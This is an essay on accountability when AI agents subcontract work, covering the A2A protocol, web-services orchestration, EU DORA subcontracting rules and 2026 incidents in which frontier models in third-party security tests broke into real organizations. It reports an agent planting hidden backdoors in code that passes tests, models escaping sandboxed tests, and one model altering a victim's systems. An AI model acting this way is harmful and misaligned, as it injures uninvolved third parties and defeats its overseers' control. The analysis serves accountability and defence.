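- What the supplier added for later use. Tomašev and colleagues describe an agent that does the job properly and also plants a hidden weakness in the code it returns. The code passes its tests, because the attacker needs the buyer to accept it.

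The use of AI belongs with the second kind. False citations in Deloitte's report made people suspect AI, but a careless person can also invent a footnote. If the tools had formatted every citation correctly, DEWR would have had no reason to ask. DEWR learned of the unapproved use because Deloitte explained itself after the errors came out.

Governments and companies try to control vendors' use of AI through contracts. Norton Rose Fulbright's *The Australian Public Service AI Plan 2025* describes new clauses that require firms on the government's consulting panels to declare any planned use of AI when they quote for work. Under the clauses, contractors remain responsible for their services whether or not they used AI. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix A* set target dates for introducing the clauses: the end of 2025 for the panels and early 2026 for general government contracts.

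The agency's model clauses on AI go further down the supply chain. According to Mallesons' *The DTA's model AI clauses*, a seller may not use AI systems that the buyer has banned, and must ensure that nobody else in its supply chain uses them for the service, including subcontractors it deals with only indirectly. DeepSeek's models are a likely example, since Australian agencies have to keep them off their systems. Yet a translation made with a DeepSeek model could match one made with another model word for word. The clause makes the seller responsible for a breach, but the buyer needs evidence besides the translation to show that one occurred.

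That evidence has to come from the process. Mallesons advises buyers to consider whether the supplier's duty to provide records should continue after the supplier stops using AI for the service, because otherwise the duty ends then. A buyer can also insist on a right to inspect the supplier, as banks in the European Union do.

For work that runs entirely on computers, Tomašev and colleagues suggest trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that can prove to an outsider which program they are running. A could refuse to send the user's details until B's server had proved that it was running an approved, unmodified program. This would protect against data theft if somebody had examined the program and found that it did not copy data elsewhere. Vendor B would also have to show its program to that examiner, which the opacity principle lets it avoid.

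With physical goods, the user can sometimes collect the missing evidence herself. She could pack a small logger with the machine part to record air pressure and temperature, and its readings would show whether the part had been on a plane. She can do this without cooperation from B or C, as long as she thinks of it before the truck arrives. No such device can track her name and address once B has copied them, so it is safer for A to send B only the data the shipment requires.

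## Web services orchestration in the 2000s

Companies that connected their software through web services in the 2000s also had to rely on work they couldn't see. Their programs called one another using three basic standards. SOAP defined the message format, WSDL described the operations a service offered, and UDDI provided a directory for finding services. WSDL and UDDI together served roughly the same purpose as A2A's agent card.

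These standards suited single calls, such as a request for a price, but a freight order takes days and needs several messages in the right order. To handle such processes, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP and other companies developed WS-BPEL, a language for writing a business process as a program that calls web services. Engineers call this orchestration. OASIS, the standards body that hosted the work, approved version 2.0 in April 2007 after nearly four years, according to InfoQ (2007).

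### Public and private processes

OASIS's *Web Services Business Process Execution Language Version 2.0* (2007) describes two kinds of process. An executable process contains every step, and software called an engine can run it. An abstract process is deliberately incomplete, and nobody runs it. A company can give it to a partner to show which messages to expect and in what order. Its author can hide a step by leaving it out or replacing it with an "opaque" marker.

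If vendor B in the freight order had written its service this way, its two processes might have looked like this:

| Stage | Public process, for vendor A | Private process |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Receive the order | Receive the order |
| Choice of carrier | Left out | Collect quotes, pick a carrier, add a margin |
| Arrangements | Left out | Book the carrier, insure the part, clear customs |
| Result | Send a shipping plan or a "customs refused" error | The same |
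| Cancellation | Accept until pickup | Accept until pickup, then cancel the carrier and the insurance |

OASIS gives two reasons for hiding the private process. The first is that "businesses obviously do not want to reveal all their internal decision making" to their partners. The second is that a company can then change its private steps without affecting what its partners see, which is useful even if it has nothing to hide. Both reasons also appear in the modern case for opacity in A2A.

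Vendor A would learn more from B's public process than from A2A, because A2A's task states are the same for a freight booking as for a translation. From the public process, A's programmers would know before the first order that a shipment could fail to clear customs, how B would report that and how long they could still cancel. They would not learn the carrier's name from either the public process or A2A.

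### Undoing a booking

A database can prevent half-finished work with a transaction, which locks the data until every change succeeds or none does. Companies can't lock each other's records for days, and OASIS adds that they would not trust each other enough to do so. In WS-BPEL, each step therefore takes effect at once, and the programmer can attach a compensation handler to make up for the step if the job fails later.

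Part of B's private process could look like this, in simplified form:

```
<scope name="ShipPart">
  <faultHandlers>
    <catch faultName="customsRefused">
      <sequence> <compensate/> <rethrow/> </sequence>
    </catch>
  </faultHandlers>
  <sequence>
    <invoke partnerLink="Carrier" operation="Book"
            outputVariable="booking">
      <compensationHandler>
        <invoke partnerLink="Carrier" operation="Cancel"
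                inputVariable="booking"/>
      </compensationHandler>
    </invoke>
    <invoke partnerLink="Insurer" operation="Insure"
            outputVariable="policy">
      <compensationHandler>
        <invoke partnerLink="Insurer" operation="Cancel"
                inputVariable="policy"/>
      </compensationHandler>
    </invoke>
    <invoke partnerLink="CustomsBroker" operation="Declare"/>
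  </sequence>
</scope>
```

A scope is a group of steps that belong together. B books carrier C for 4,100 euros, insures the machine part and asks a customs broker to declare it, because Norway is outside the European Union. The broker refuses because an invoice is missing, and its service returns a fault, which is an error with a name. The engine then does the following:

1. It stops any step in the scope that is still running.
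2. It finds the fault handler for "customsRefused". If B's programmers had not written one, a default handler would have done the same work.
3. It runs the compensation handlers in reverse order, so it cancels the insurance first and then the carrier, using the confirmation that C returned.
4. It passes the fault on, and B's process can report to A that customs refused the part.

The engine doesn't try to undo the customs declaration, because a compensation handler becomes available only when its step has succeeded. If the broker charged a fee before refusing, B's programmers would have to deal with the fee in a fault handler.

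Reverse order is a sensible default because a later step often depends on an earlier one, as the insurance might depend on C's booking number. The engine may undo steps in parallel if they could run in parallel. Programmers can choose another order, and OASIS gives an example in which they should. A company books an employee's flight and then gives the employee a payroll advance for the trip, but it must cancel the flight before it can take back the advance.

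Compensation doesn't restore the original situation exactly. If C keeps 600 euros for a late cancellation, vendor B loses that money even though its process worked as designed. If the truck has already left, C may refuse to cancel. The compensation handler then fails too, and unless B's programmers planned for that, a person has to sort out the booking.

The mechanism also doesn't extend beyond one company. OASIS describes it as "purely local" to a single running process and treats agreement among several companies about the outcome as out of scope. B can ask C to cancel, but whether C cancels its own ferry slot depends on C. A user who cancels an A2A task faces the same uncertainty. WS-BPEL's advantage is that it gave B's programmers an obvious place to write the cancellation in advance, next to the booking.

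### When a person has to act

A fault handler can contain any steps, so B's process could ask the customer for the missing invoice and try again instead of wastefully cancelling the whole shipment. WS-BPEL 2.0 had an activity for calling a service but none for asking a person. OASIS's later *WS-BPEL Extension for People (BPEL4People) Specification Version 1.1* acknowledged that many business processes need people in practice, and added an activity for them.

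That extension uses WS-HumanTask, which OASIS's *Web Services* (2010) defines. A human task is a service that a person performs, such as approving a mortgage. The program that requests it receives an answer as it would from any other service. People can have several roles in a task:

- **Potential owners** may claim the task. Whoever claims it becomes the actual owner and does the work.
- **Excluded owners** may not claim it. A company might exclude an employee from approving his own expenses.
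- **Stakeholders** are "ultimately responsible for the oversight and outcome" of the task. They can forward it or deal with a missed deadline.
- **Business administrators** can do the same for every task of that type.
- **Notification recipients** receive news about the task but don't have to act.

Every running task must have at least one stakeholder and one business administrator. If a search of the staff directory finds no potential owner, the administrator must nominate one, so a request can't go unassigned without anyone noticing.

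A task can have a start deadline and a completion deadline, both measured from its creation. If the task misses either one, an escalation notifies someone or reassigns the task. In OASIS's example, nobody has started to review an insurance claim after three days. If the claim is under 10,000 euros, the software reminds the potential owners, and also notifies the regional manager if the claim has high priority. It reassigns a larger claim to an employee named Alan.

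For the missing invoice, B could make the user and a colleague in her warehouse potential owners of the task, remind them after an hour, and give it to her manager after three. B would need a completion deadline as well as a start deadline, because a start deadline lapses as soon as somebody opens the task, even if that person then forgets about it.

### What an A2A pause leaves out

An A2A interrupted state, in which a task waits for input or authorization, contains much less information. According to Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for the protocol's messages, a task's status consists of a state, a message and a timestamp.

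| Question | WS-HumanTask | A2A interrupted state |
|---|---|---|
| What does the person have to decide? | Subject, description and input data | Whatever the remote agent puts in the message |
| What answers can she give? | Optional list, such as "Approve" and "Reject" | No field |
| Who may answer? | Potential and excluded owners | No field |
| Who is responsible for the outcome? | At least one stakeholder | No field |
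| When must she answer? | Start and completion deadlines | No field |
| What happens if she doesn't? | Notification or reassignment | No field |
| How urgent is it? | Priority from 0 to 10 | No field |
| Who answered? | Actual owner, and a history of events with names and times | A message with the role "user" |
| What larger job is it part of? | Parent task | No parent field, though tasks can share a context |

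A remote agent could put a deadline or a list of answers into its message as structured data, but the client might not be programmed to read it. Google Cloud describes the authorization state in terms of "authentication", which means proving who someone is, whereas the A2A specification also uses the state for a person's permission. A developer who read only Google Cloud's description might not think to use the state to request approval.

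When the ferry was full, B answered C's question itself and chose the flight that left B a larger margin. With WS-HumanTask, the question could have been a task with the user as its only potential owner, and the task's history would show who answered. But whoever defines a task chooses its owners, so if B defined it, B could name its own staff.

WS-HumanTask also handles cancellation better. If a parent task ends early, its unfinished subtasks end too, so nobody keeps working on an abandoned job. This again requires a single system to manage the parent task and all its subtasks, whereas vendors A, B and C each run their own.

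### What became of the standards

WS-BPEL had serious backing at first. InfoQ listed engines from Oracle and IBM, along with ActiveBPEL and Apache ODE, while Microsoft supported the language mostly as an add-on for working with other companies' software. WS-BPEL became a full OASIS standard, but WS-HumanTask 1.1 reached only committee specification, one step below, in August 2010. In September 2012, OASIS opened a 15-day public review of corrections to WS-HumanTask and said the committee met periodically to fix reported defects (OASIS, 2012).

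The standards did not disappear entirely. Informatica's *Participants and Tasks*, an undated help page for a commercial product, explains how to assign groups of employees to the potential owner role in a BPEL process. But A2A's designers wrote their own task format and states instead of building on either standard.

The official records don't include an explanation, or show how many companies ever used these standards with outside partners. Part of the reason may be the complexity of the specifications. WS-BPEL's runs to about 260 pages and WS-HumanTask's to more than 200, including appendices, and both depend on several other standards. The WS-HumanTask committee added a simpler "lean task" to version 1.1 because it considered defining an ordinary task with WSDL beyond the abilities of small teams and individuals who just needed some work done.

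The standards also had competition. In 2011, version 2.0 of BPMN, a notation for drawing business processes, specified how software should run the drawings directly. Meanwhile, many web developers moved to lighter interfaces that exchange JSON over ordinary web requests, as A2A does. These changes probably drew companies away from WS-BPEL, though it is hard to say how much each mattered.

If the complexity of WS-HumanTask was part of the problem, adding all of its fields to A2A would be a mistake. A deadline and the name of the person who must answer would be a better start. Without them, a question about a full ferry could go unanswered until the flight is also full.

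### Where agents differ

Web services orchestration is strongest as a precedent for hiding a company's internal steps behind an agreed interface. The WS-BPEL specification treats this as compatible with long-running work between companies, provided that the public interface describes failures and cancellations as well as successes. A2A vendors could publish the same information about their agents without revealing their prompts or suppliers.

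The comparison with agents is weaker on instructions, because a WS-BPEL process follows fixed rules. B's order form might have included a field for permitted means of transport. If B's programmers forgot to copy that field into the booking with C, the process would drop it every time, and one test order could reveal the mistake. An agent might pass on "not by air" for one order and lose it for the next. If B's form had no such field, however, the user could not have stated her condition. She would have had to telephone, and much of the appeal of an agent that reads prose is that it spares her the call.

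Engines also had to check a process before running it. They rejected processes with two identical fault handlers, for example, or with two groups of steps that each depended on the other. A2A has no comparable check for an agent's instructions, and testing an agent with sample orders only shows how it behaved on those orders.

Subcontracting was also more predictable than it is with agents. A WS-BPEL process declared a link for each kind of partner, such as a carrier or a customs broker. It could switch carriers while it ran, but only to one that offered the same operations in the same format. Vendor B's programmers therefore knew what kinds of company would take part, if not always which ones. An agent can read the card of a carrier that nobody at vendor B has heard of and send it work minutes later.

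This freedom makes compensation harder, because nobody can write the undo step in advance for an action the agent has not yet chosen. B could still keep the principle by having ordinary code record how to cancel each booking, and at what cost, before letting the agent make it. If customs then failed, the code could cancel the bookings in reverse order. An agent would have to ask a person before using a carrier whose server does not support cancellation.

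## Subcontracting rules for banks in the European Union

An agent can send work to a company it discovered minutes earlier, but a bank in the European Union may not let a supplier do this with the bank's most important work. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), known as the Digital Operational Resilience Act or DORA, has applied since 17 January 2025 to the EU's roughly 22,000 banks, insurers and other financial companies. It covers risks from information and communication technology (ICT), and Articles 28 to 30 deal with technology that these companies buy from others. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/532* (2025) adds detailed rules on subcontracting.

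The Commission adopted the delegated regulation on 24 March 2025, a few weeks before Google published A2A, so its drafters were not thinking of agents that delegate work to other agents. However, DORA's preamble defines ICT services broadly, as digital and data services provided on an ongoing basis, so a remote agent that a bank uses every day would normally qualify.

The freight order falls outside these rules because it involves no financial company. Suppose instead that a bank runs agent A to process mortgage applications. A sends each applicant's payslips and account statements to agent B, which extracts the income and debts. B passes documents in foreign languages to agent C, which translates them. The bank classes mortgage lending as a "critical or important function", so the strictest duties apply.

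### Responsibility and the register

Under Article 28 of DORA, a bank that buys technology remains fully responsible for its obligations under DORA and financial services law. If C turns a monthly salary into a yearly one and A wrongly rejects the applicant, the bank can't satisfy its supervisor by blaming C. It also can't rely on B's assurance that C was competent, because the delegated regulation leaves final responsibility with the bank even when a supplier has assessed its own subcontractors. The contract must make B responsible for C's work, so the bank can pursue B even if it never learns what went wrong at C. Liability law determines whether the applicant can claim compensation.

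The bank must keep a register of all its contracts for ICT services, marking those that support critical or important functions. It reports new arrangements to its supervisor at least once a year and provides the full register on request. According to the delegated regulation's preamble, the register also identifies subcontractors whose failure would impair the security or continuity of a critical service. C belongs in the register if B can't handle foreign payslips without it, and the company that supplies B's language model probably belongs there too. Under A2A's opacity principle, B need not disclose its model, but the EU rules have no exception for subcontractors that a supplier regards as its tools.

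The register can also show that two agents whose answers the bank compares both depend on C. Their agent cards would not show this. Article 29 requires the bank to consider this kind of concentration before signing a contract, and the delegated regulation covers cases where a supplier relies on one or a few subcontractors.

### Before the contract

Before a bank hires a vendor for a critical service, it must decide whether the vendor may subcontract any part of that service. It may sign the contract only if it has assessed that ten conditions hold. The vendor must be able to choose and assess subcontractors, name all the relevant ones to the bank, and monitor them with adequate staff and money. The bank needs enough expertise of its own to monitor the subcontracted service. It must also have assessed what would happen if a subcontractor failed, the risks of the subcontractor's location, and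 any obstacles to an audit.

Under Article 29, the bank also has to judge whether a long or complex chain would prevent it from fully monitoring the work or its supervisor from overseeing the bank. It must repeat much of the assessment periodically, because C might move its servers or lose its best staff after the bank approves it.

The contract must then state which services B may subcontract and under what conditions. The bank might permit B to subcontract translation but not the extraction of income. A2A makes this restriction easy to break because B's request to C is free text. If B attaches a Norwegian payslip and asks, "What does this person earn in a year?", C has to extract the income to answer. The bank could have the right to end the contract over this, but it would have to read the message to discover the breach.

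An earlier draft would have given the bank more to do. The Commission rejected it in January 2025 because its article on monitoring the subcontracting chain went beyond the powers in DORA, according to Bauer Group's *RTS (EU) 2025/532*, a company's guide to the rules. The Commission then adopted the regulation without that article. In the final version, B must monitor C and report to the bank, and C reports to the bank directly only if the parties agree. This resembles the proposal by Tomašev and colleagues that each agent monitor the agent it hired, with the important addition that the bank can carry out its own inspections.

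### Access and audit

For critical services, Article 30 of DORA requires the contract to give the bank, anyone it appoints, and its supervisor "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit". They can also copy documents on site if the documents are critical to the supplier's operations. Under the delegated regulation, the subcontractor has to grant the same rights as the supplier.

An auditor could therefore ask to see B's prompts, the message B sent with a payslip, and the rule B used to choose C. A2A has no operation that lets a client request any of these, and the bank isn't C's client anyway. The access rights must come from the contract, and C's staff would have to supply the records outside the protocol.

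The right to inspect has two exceptions. If an inspection would affect other clients' rights, the bank and the supplier may agree on another form of assurance. For example, an independent auditor could examine a server that holds several banks' documents and report only on the controls that protect this bank's documents. Microenterprises, the smallest financial companies, may agree to leave inspection to an independent third party, which saves them the expense of their own audit but lets the supplier choose the examiner.

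The contract should also specify how long B and C must keep their messages and technical logs, because audits happen long after most tasks have finished.

### Changing the chain, or leaving it

If B wants to replace C, it must tell the bank early enough for the bank to assess the effect. The contract sets a reasonable notice period, and B may make a material change only once the bank approves it or the period ends without an objection. By contrast, an unanswered authorization request in A2A can leave a task paused indefinitely. If the bank finds the change too risky, it must object before the period ends and ask B to modify the change.

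Under the delegated regulation, the bank can reserve the right to end the contract if B goes ahead despite an objection, acts without approval before the notice period is over, or subcontracts a critical service when the contract doesn't explicitly allow it. DORA also requires a tested exit plan with alternative suppliers. B must continue the service during a transition period so that the bank can move without disrupting its customers.

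A2A is more useful for leaving a vendor than for any of the earlier duties, because the bank can replace B with another vendor's agent without a new private interface. The bank would still need to assess the new vendor and recover the applicants' data.

| Duty | What A2A offers | What the contract has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Know who takes part | B's card, which may omit its company's name and has no field for C | B's duty to name C |
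| Limit what B passes on | Free-text instructions | A list of services B may subcontract |
| Know where the data goes | No standard field | The countries where B and C work and store data |
| Inspect the work | Messages and artifacts from the bank's own exchange with B | Access and audit rights at both companies |
| Control a change of subcontractor | An authorization pause, if B chooses to use it | Notice, a right to object and a right to leave |
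| Move to another supplier | A common interface | A transition period and the return of data |

An A2A extension could make some of the information in the right-hand column machine-readable, such as C's name and the country of its servers. The contract would still have to require B to support the extension.

### Subcontractors chosen at run time

The hardest case is an agent that chooses its own subcontractor. Suppose B's agent receives a Norwegian payslip, reads the card of a translation agent it has never used, and sends it the payslip two seconds later. The bank has had no notice, nobody has assessed the translator, and the translator has granted no audit rights. If the contract had required 30 days' notice, B would have had to wait that long before sending the payslip.

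An A2A pause wouldn't solve this, because the regulation calls for somebody to have assessed the new translator's finances, security and staff. If B set its task to "authorization required", a loan officer could approve the translator within a minute, but she couldn't make that assessment in that time.

A workable answer is for the bank and B to agree in advance on a list of five translation agents that they have assessed. B's agent could then choose among them by language, price or speed. Ordinary code at B, which the model can't override, would block all others. The Verified Execution Trace would include the signed list of permitted agents, so an honest translator that isn't on it could also reject the work. B could add a sixth agent after the usual notice.

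Such lists get long quickly if subcontractors may also subcontract. If each of the five translators could use five others, the bank might have to consider 30 companies (5 + 5 × 5) for one step in a mortgage application. A bank would probably allow only one more level of subcontracting, or none. This gives up much of the flexibility that makes agents attractive, but when payslips are involved, an unknown translator is a bigger risk to the bank than a slow one. For work that doesn't support a critical or important function, such as finding a caterer, the delegated regulation doesn't apply and the bank can be less strict.

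The definition of ICT services may leave a gap, because B could argue that a translator it used once didn't provide a service "on an ongoing basis". But if B used a different translator every day, the bank would depend on translation continuously, even though no single translator had an ongoing role. A supervisor would probably look at the service as a whole, but neither regulation settles the point.

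### The rules in practice

In 2024 the European Supervisory Authorities, the EU's supervisors for banking, insurance and pensions, and securities markets, ran a voluntary trial of the registers. PostTrade 360's *ESAs quality in registers of information under DORA not out of reach* reports that 1,039 companies took part and that the authorities analyzed 947 registers. Only 6.5% passed every data quality check. Half of the others failed fewer than five of the 116 checks, according to ESMA (2024), the securities authority. Linklaters' *EU says good quality DORA registers are within reach* attributes 86% of the errors to missing mandatory information.

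These were first attempts on a "best effort" basis, so they are weak evidence of how good the registers are now. Comparable figures for the compulsory submissions of 2025 and 2026 don't seem to be public. A check for missing information also can't detect a subcontractor that B never mentioned, since the bank wouldn't know that an entry was missing.

Even imperfect registers gave supervisors a view that no single bank has. The European Supervisory Authorities used the registers to identify suppliers on which much of the financial sector depends (ESMA, *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025). They considered how important each supplier was to the system, whether it supported critical functions and how easily customers could replace it. In November 2025 they named 19 critical providers, including large cloud companies, data centers, network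 operators and makers of financial software (Morgan Lewis, *DORA*, 2025).

The authorities now oversee these providers directly. They set up joint examination teams by the end of 2025 and planned to collect oversight fees from 2026, according to the European Supervisory Authorities' *Joint Committee Annual Report 2025* (2026). *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that the list includes some EU subsidiaries but that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited. PwC Legal noted in mid-2026 that the authorities had taken no enforcement action against any of the 19. The United Kingdom has a similar regime for critical suppliers to finance, but its Treasury had not yet named any when EU and UK regulators agreed to cooperate in January 2026, according to Mondaq's *EU–UK Financial Regulators Collaborate On Oversight Of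 Critical ICT Third-Party Providers*.

Financial companies reported 3,383 major ICT incidents in 2025, and about 29% of them began with a third party, according to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA*. Two-thirds of all the incidents caused little or no disruption. These figures can't show whether DORA has made suppliers more reliable, because 2025 was the first year of reporting. They also don't show how many incidents began with a subcontractor such as C.

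In July 2026 the European Supervisory Authorities addressed the risk that attackers will use advanced AI models to find weak links in supply chains. Their *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026) suggests, as an example and not a new requirement, that banks assess, monitor and enforce security standards across the whole chain, including hardware makers and open-source communities. It doesn't discuss agents that choose their own subcontractors. The authorities have asked critical providers how they manage AI risks and expect to cover the subject in their 2027 examinations.

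### Who can insist on the terms

DORA's preamble says that financial companies often struggle to negotiate terms that meet their regulatory needs. Even companies with audit rights in their contracts have had trouble using them. Suppliers often sell the same standard service to many kinds of customer and have little reason to change it for one small bank.

The law strengthens the bank's position, because a supplier that refuses audit rights for critical services loses that business with every bank that follows the rules. Article 30 also requires both sides to consider standard clauses from public authorities, which would spare a small bank some of the drafting. But a supplier can still resist terms that go further than the law requires. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA*, written by lawyers who act for suppliers, advises suppliers to learn the limits of what banks have to demand.

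Reliable cost figures are hard to find, but the duties clearly take time. If 200 banks use B, each must assess B and C and has the right to audit them. Shared auditors or an independent report could avoid much of the repetition. DORA lets banks take their size and risk into account, but a bank with a three-person risk department must still judge whether it can monitor a chain of agents. It may reasonably decide not to let B subcontract at all.

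### Private from rivals, open to auditors

Under these rules, B can keep its prompts and supplier list from the public and competing vendors, but it must tell the bank who C is and open its records to the bank and the supervisor. The rules fall between A2A's opacity and full disclosure. They separate information the customer needs routinely, such as names and locations, from information needed only for checks or investigations.

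The freight order would need a slightly different version, because B wants to hide its margin from vendor A. An independent auditor, rather than A, could compare the message B received with the one B sent, and report that "not by air" was missing from the second without revealing the price. B would have to accept the auditor in its contract with A, and identify C to A or at least to the auditor.

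The user in the freight order would also lack the enforcement that makes the arrangement work for banks. A supervisor can require a bank to fix its contracts, so the bank has to press B, and B has to press C. No supervisor makes vendor A do the same for a customer shipping one machine part.

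## The 2026 security-test incidents and the problem of many hands

Under EU rules, a bank is accountable for its suppliers' mistakes. Without such a rule, each company in a chain can blame another, sometimes with good reason. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, a name that goes back to Dennis Thompson's *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), which describes how so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result.

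He judged each person by whether something they did or failed to do contributed to the result, and whether they acted freely and knowingly. He rejected the two usual answers, which are to blame whoever is in charge or to blame everyone together. Officials can offer excuses on either criterion, by denying that they contributed or by pleading pressure or ignorance.

Thompson's *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014) makes the criteria easier to apply. Investigators should describe the result narrowly, since perhaps no one person caused an oil spill, but somebody skipped a particular safety check. Ignorance is also a poor excuse for a kind of mistake so common that any competent official would expect it. Thompson separates responsibility (having contributed to a result) from accountability (having to answer for it).

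Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, revisit her work, with Nissenbaum as one of the team. Besides many hands, she named three other barriers to accountability:

- **"Bugs".** Developers can treat errors as a natural hazard of software, for which nobody is at fault. Vendor B might say that language models sometimes drop a condition.
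- **The computer as scapegoat.** People blame the machine, which has no moral agency. "The carrier's agent picked the plane" leaves out whoever decided what that agent could book.
- **Ownership without liability.** A company keeps control of its software while its terms of service disclaim responsibility for what the software does.

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, point out that the many hands now often belong to separate companies, each controlling one piece of a system. A company usually knows whom it deals with, and perhaps whom those companies deal with, but little beyond that. They call this limit the accountability horizon. Under EU data protection law, people have a right to know who received their personal data, but a company that doesn't know may give only the categories of recipient. Vendor A might therefore be able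 to tell the user only that her address went to "freight companies".

### One testing firm and four AI companies

AI companies hire the startup Irregular to find out, before release, what harm their models could do to computer security. Irregular builds simulated company networks and has a model attack them. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google went beyond these simulations and entered the systems of real organizations.

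In these tests, no vendor's agent delegated work to another's, as would happen in an A2A chain. But the companies themselves formed a chain, in which an AI company supplied the model, Irregular supplied the test, and the models entered organizations that had not agreed to any of it.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to one scenario, in which the model helps a malicious employee obtain data from his employer. The employer's name, which Irregular's engineers invented, matched a real domain, and the test environment had a live internet connection. In a few runs, models mistook the real company for the simulated one.

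| AI company | When the public learned | How the company learned | Organizations entered | Its account of the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July | From its own records | Three, later four | A misunderstanding with Irregular |
| OpenAI | By 5 August | From Irregular, in late July | At least one | A misconfigured test environment |
| Meta | 5 August | From Irregular, in late July | One | A misconfiguration by Irregular |
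| Google | 18 September | From Irregular, in late July | Three | The model took real sites for part of the test |

The third column relies on Irregular's statement, reported in The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*, that it told the AI developers in late July. Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken out of an isolated test and reached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's own assessment describes a later, much larger search that found four incidents in total, all in tests built by the same partner.

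Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face breach had a different cause, because the agent found its own way onto the internet. Some coverage conflates the two. Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*, which relays The Guardian, lists Hugging Face among the breaches connected with Irregular.

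Irregular writes that several models targeted the same real domain, so the fourth column can't be added up to get the number of victims. One small company may have received notices from several AI companies, each describing what looked like a separate attack. The Record reports that Irregular did not give a total.

Only Irregular was in a position to see all four cases as one. Vendor B is in the same position in the freight order. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that the events should therefore be read as a problem of managing a supplier with one faulty test environment, rather than as four companies losing control of their models, which would have raised questions about what the models can do.

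### What the companies said about fault

Meta's spokesperson blamed the breach on "a misconfiguration by Irregular", its supplier (quoted in Willison, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). OpenAI also cited a misconfigured environment (Willison, 2026, *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*). Anthropic accepted part of the fault, describing a "misunderstanding between us and" its partner (quoted by Willison).

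Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, emphasized the model's restraint, saying that in all three cases "the model stopped". According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google saw no need for a public announcement because its safety checks had worked as intended. Antena 3 gives a different reason, that the models had done no damage. Google confirmed the breaches only after The Wall Street Journal reported them.

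Irregular took the blame for the name, attributing it to "human oversight". It was less direct about the internet connection, writing that "internet access was unintentionally made available" without saying by whom. Thompson criticizes the official inquiry into the 11 September 2001 attacks for the same omission. A reformer cannot tell from a phrase such as "information was not shared" whose job needs to change.

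The accounts also differ on who chose the targets. BTW Media's *Anthropic says Claude models breached three organisations during cyber tests* reports that Anthropic set the targets and Irregular ran the environment, whereas Irregular writes that its engineers picked the fictional company's name. Both could be true if Anthropic decided what kind of data the model should look for and Irregular built the company around it. This matters because the choice of name was one of the mistakes.

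### How long the affected companies waited

Google's Gemini model entered the three companies' systems in May. Google told the authorities and says it ensured that the three companies "were made aware", but it gave no date. If Google learned of the breaches only in late July, it could not have warned anyone until at least seven weeks after they happened. The public learned of them about seven weeks after late July.

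Anthropic's earliest incident was in April, so the affected organization could not have heard from Anthropic for at least eleven weeks. BTW Media reports that two of the first three organizations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. Those two depended on notice from a company they had no dealings with.

Governments can also be told late, as Australia's was after an OpenAI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system.

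Irregular says nobody noticed the incidents sooner because they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. It adds that ordinary monitoring software flags almost everything the model does in such tests, because their logs are full of attacks by design.

Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs and found six that had reached outside organizations, about 1 in 23,500. A reviewer who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of reading at least one of the six.

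But a reviewer did not have to read at random, because software could have checked for traffic leaving the simulated network. A sealed test should have had none, and the check would not have required judging whether the model's behavior looked suspicious. Anthropic published its own disclosure nine days after OpenAI's, so the evidence was easy enough to find once someone looked.

Telling the affected companies and telling the public are separate duties. A private notice lets a company change its passwords and check its data, while a public one also helps companies nobody has identified yet and other customers of the same tester. Irregular writes that it timed its report to follow the public comments of all the relevant customers, out of respect for their processes. That gave the slowest customer control over when the public heard the full story, and Google had not planned to announce anything.

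### Testing the distinctions

Thompson's advice to describe a failure narrowly works well here. "AI models broke into real companies" has many authors, but each smaller failure has only one or two:

| What went wrong | Who could have prevented it | The available excuse |
|---|---|---|
| The test had a live internet connection | Irregular, or an AI company that checked | Each side misunderstood the setup |
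| The invented name belonged to a real company | Irregular | The real domain was little known |
| Anthropic's prompt told the model that it had no internet access | Anthropic, by checking first | The prompt would have been true in a sealed test |
| Nobody noticed for weeks | Irregular and the AI companies | The cases were rare and hard to spot |
| The public learned in stages | Each AI company, and Irregular | Each had its own disclosure process |

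**Causal contribution** is too broad a test of blame. Anthropic's prompt contributed, because a model that believes everything around it is simulated has less reason to hesitate at a real website. So did Anthropic's decision to run its models without their usual security safeguards, which is standard in such tests. Even the main victim contributed, because its site lacked several common security practices, according to Irregular. But Cooper and colleagues define blame as causation plus fault, and the victim did no wrong to Irregular or Anthropic by leaving its own site poorly protected.

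Judged by **control**, responsibility falls mostly on Irregular, which ran the environment and could have closed the connection. The AI companies controlled how the models behaved. ETV Bharat reports that Gemini stopped when it realized the systems were real, whereas Anthropic's Claude did not. If so, training affected how far each intrusion went. But the evidence is thin. The account of Gemini's behavior comes from Google itself, BTW Media reports that Anthropic's three models behaved differently from one another, and Irregular thinks the incident reveals nothing notable about any particular model.

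The harm also varied, though it is hard to say why. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites a person familiar with the matter who said that Meta's model had changed the hacked company's internal systems. The test environment alone would not easily explain why one model changed systems and another stopped.

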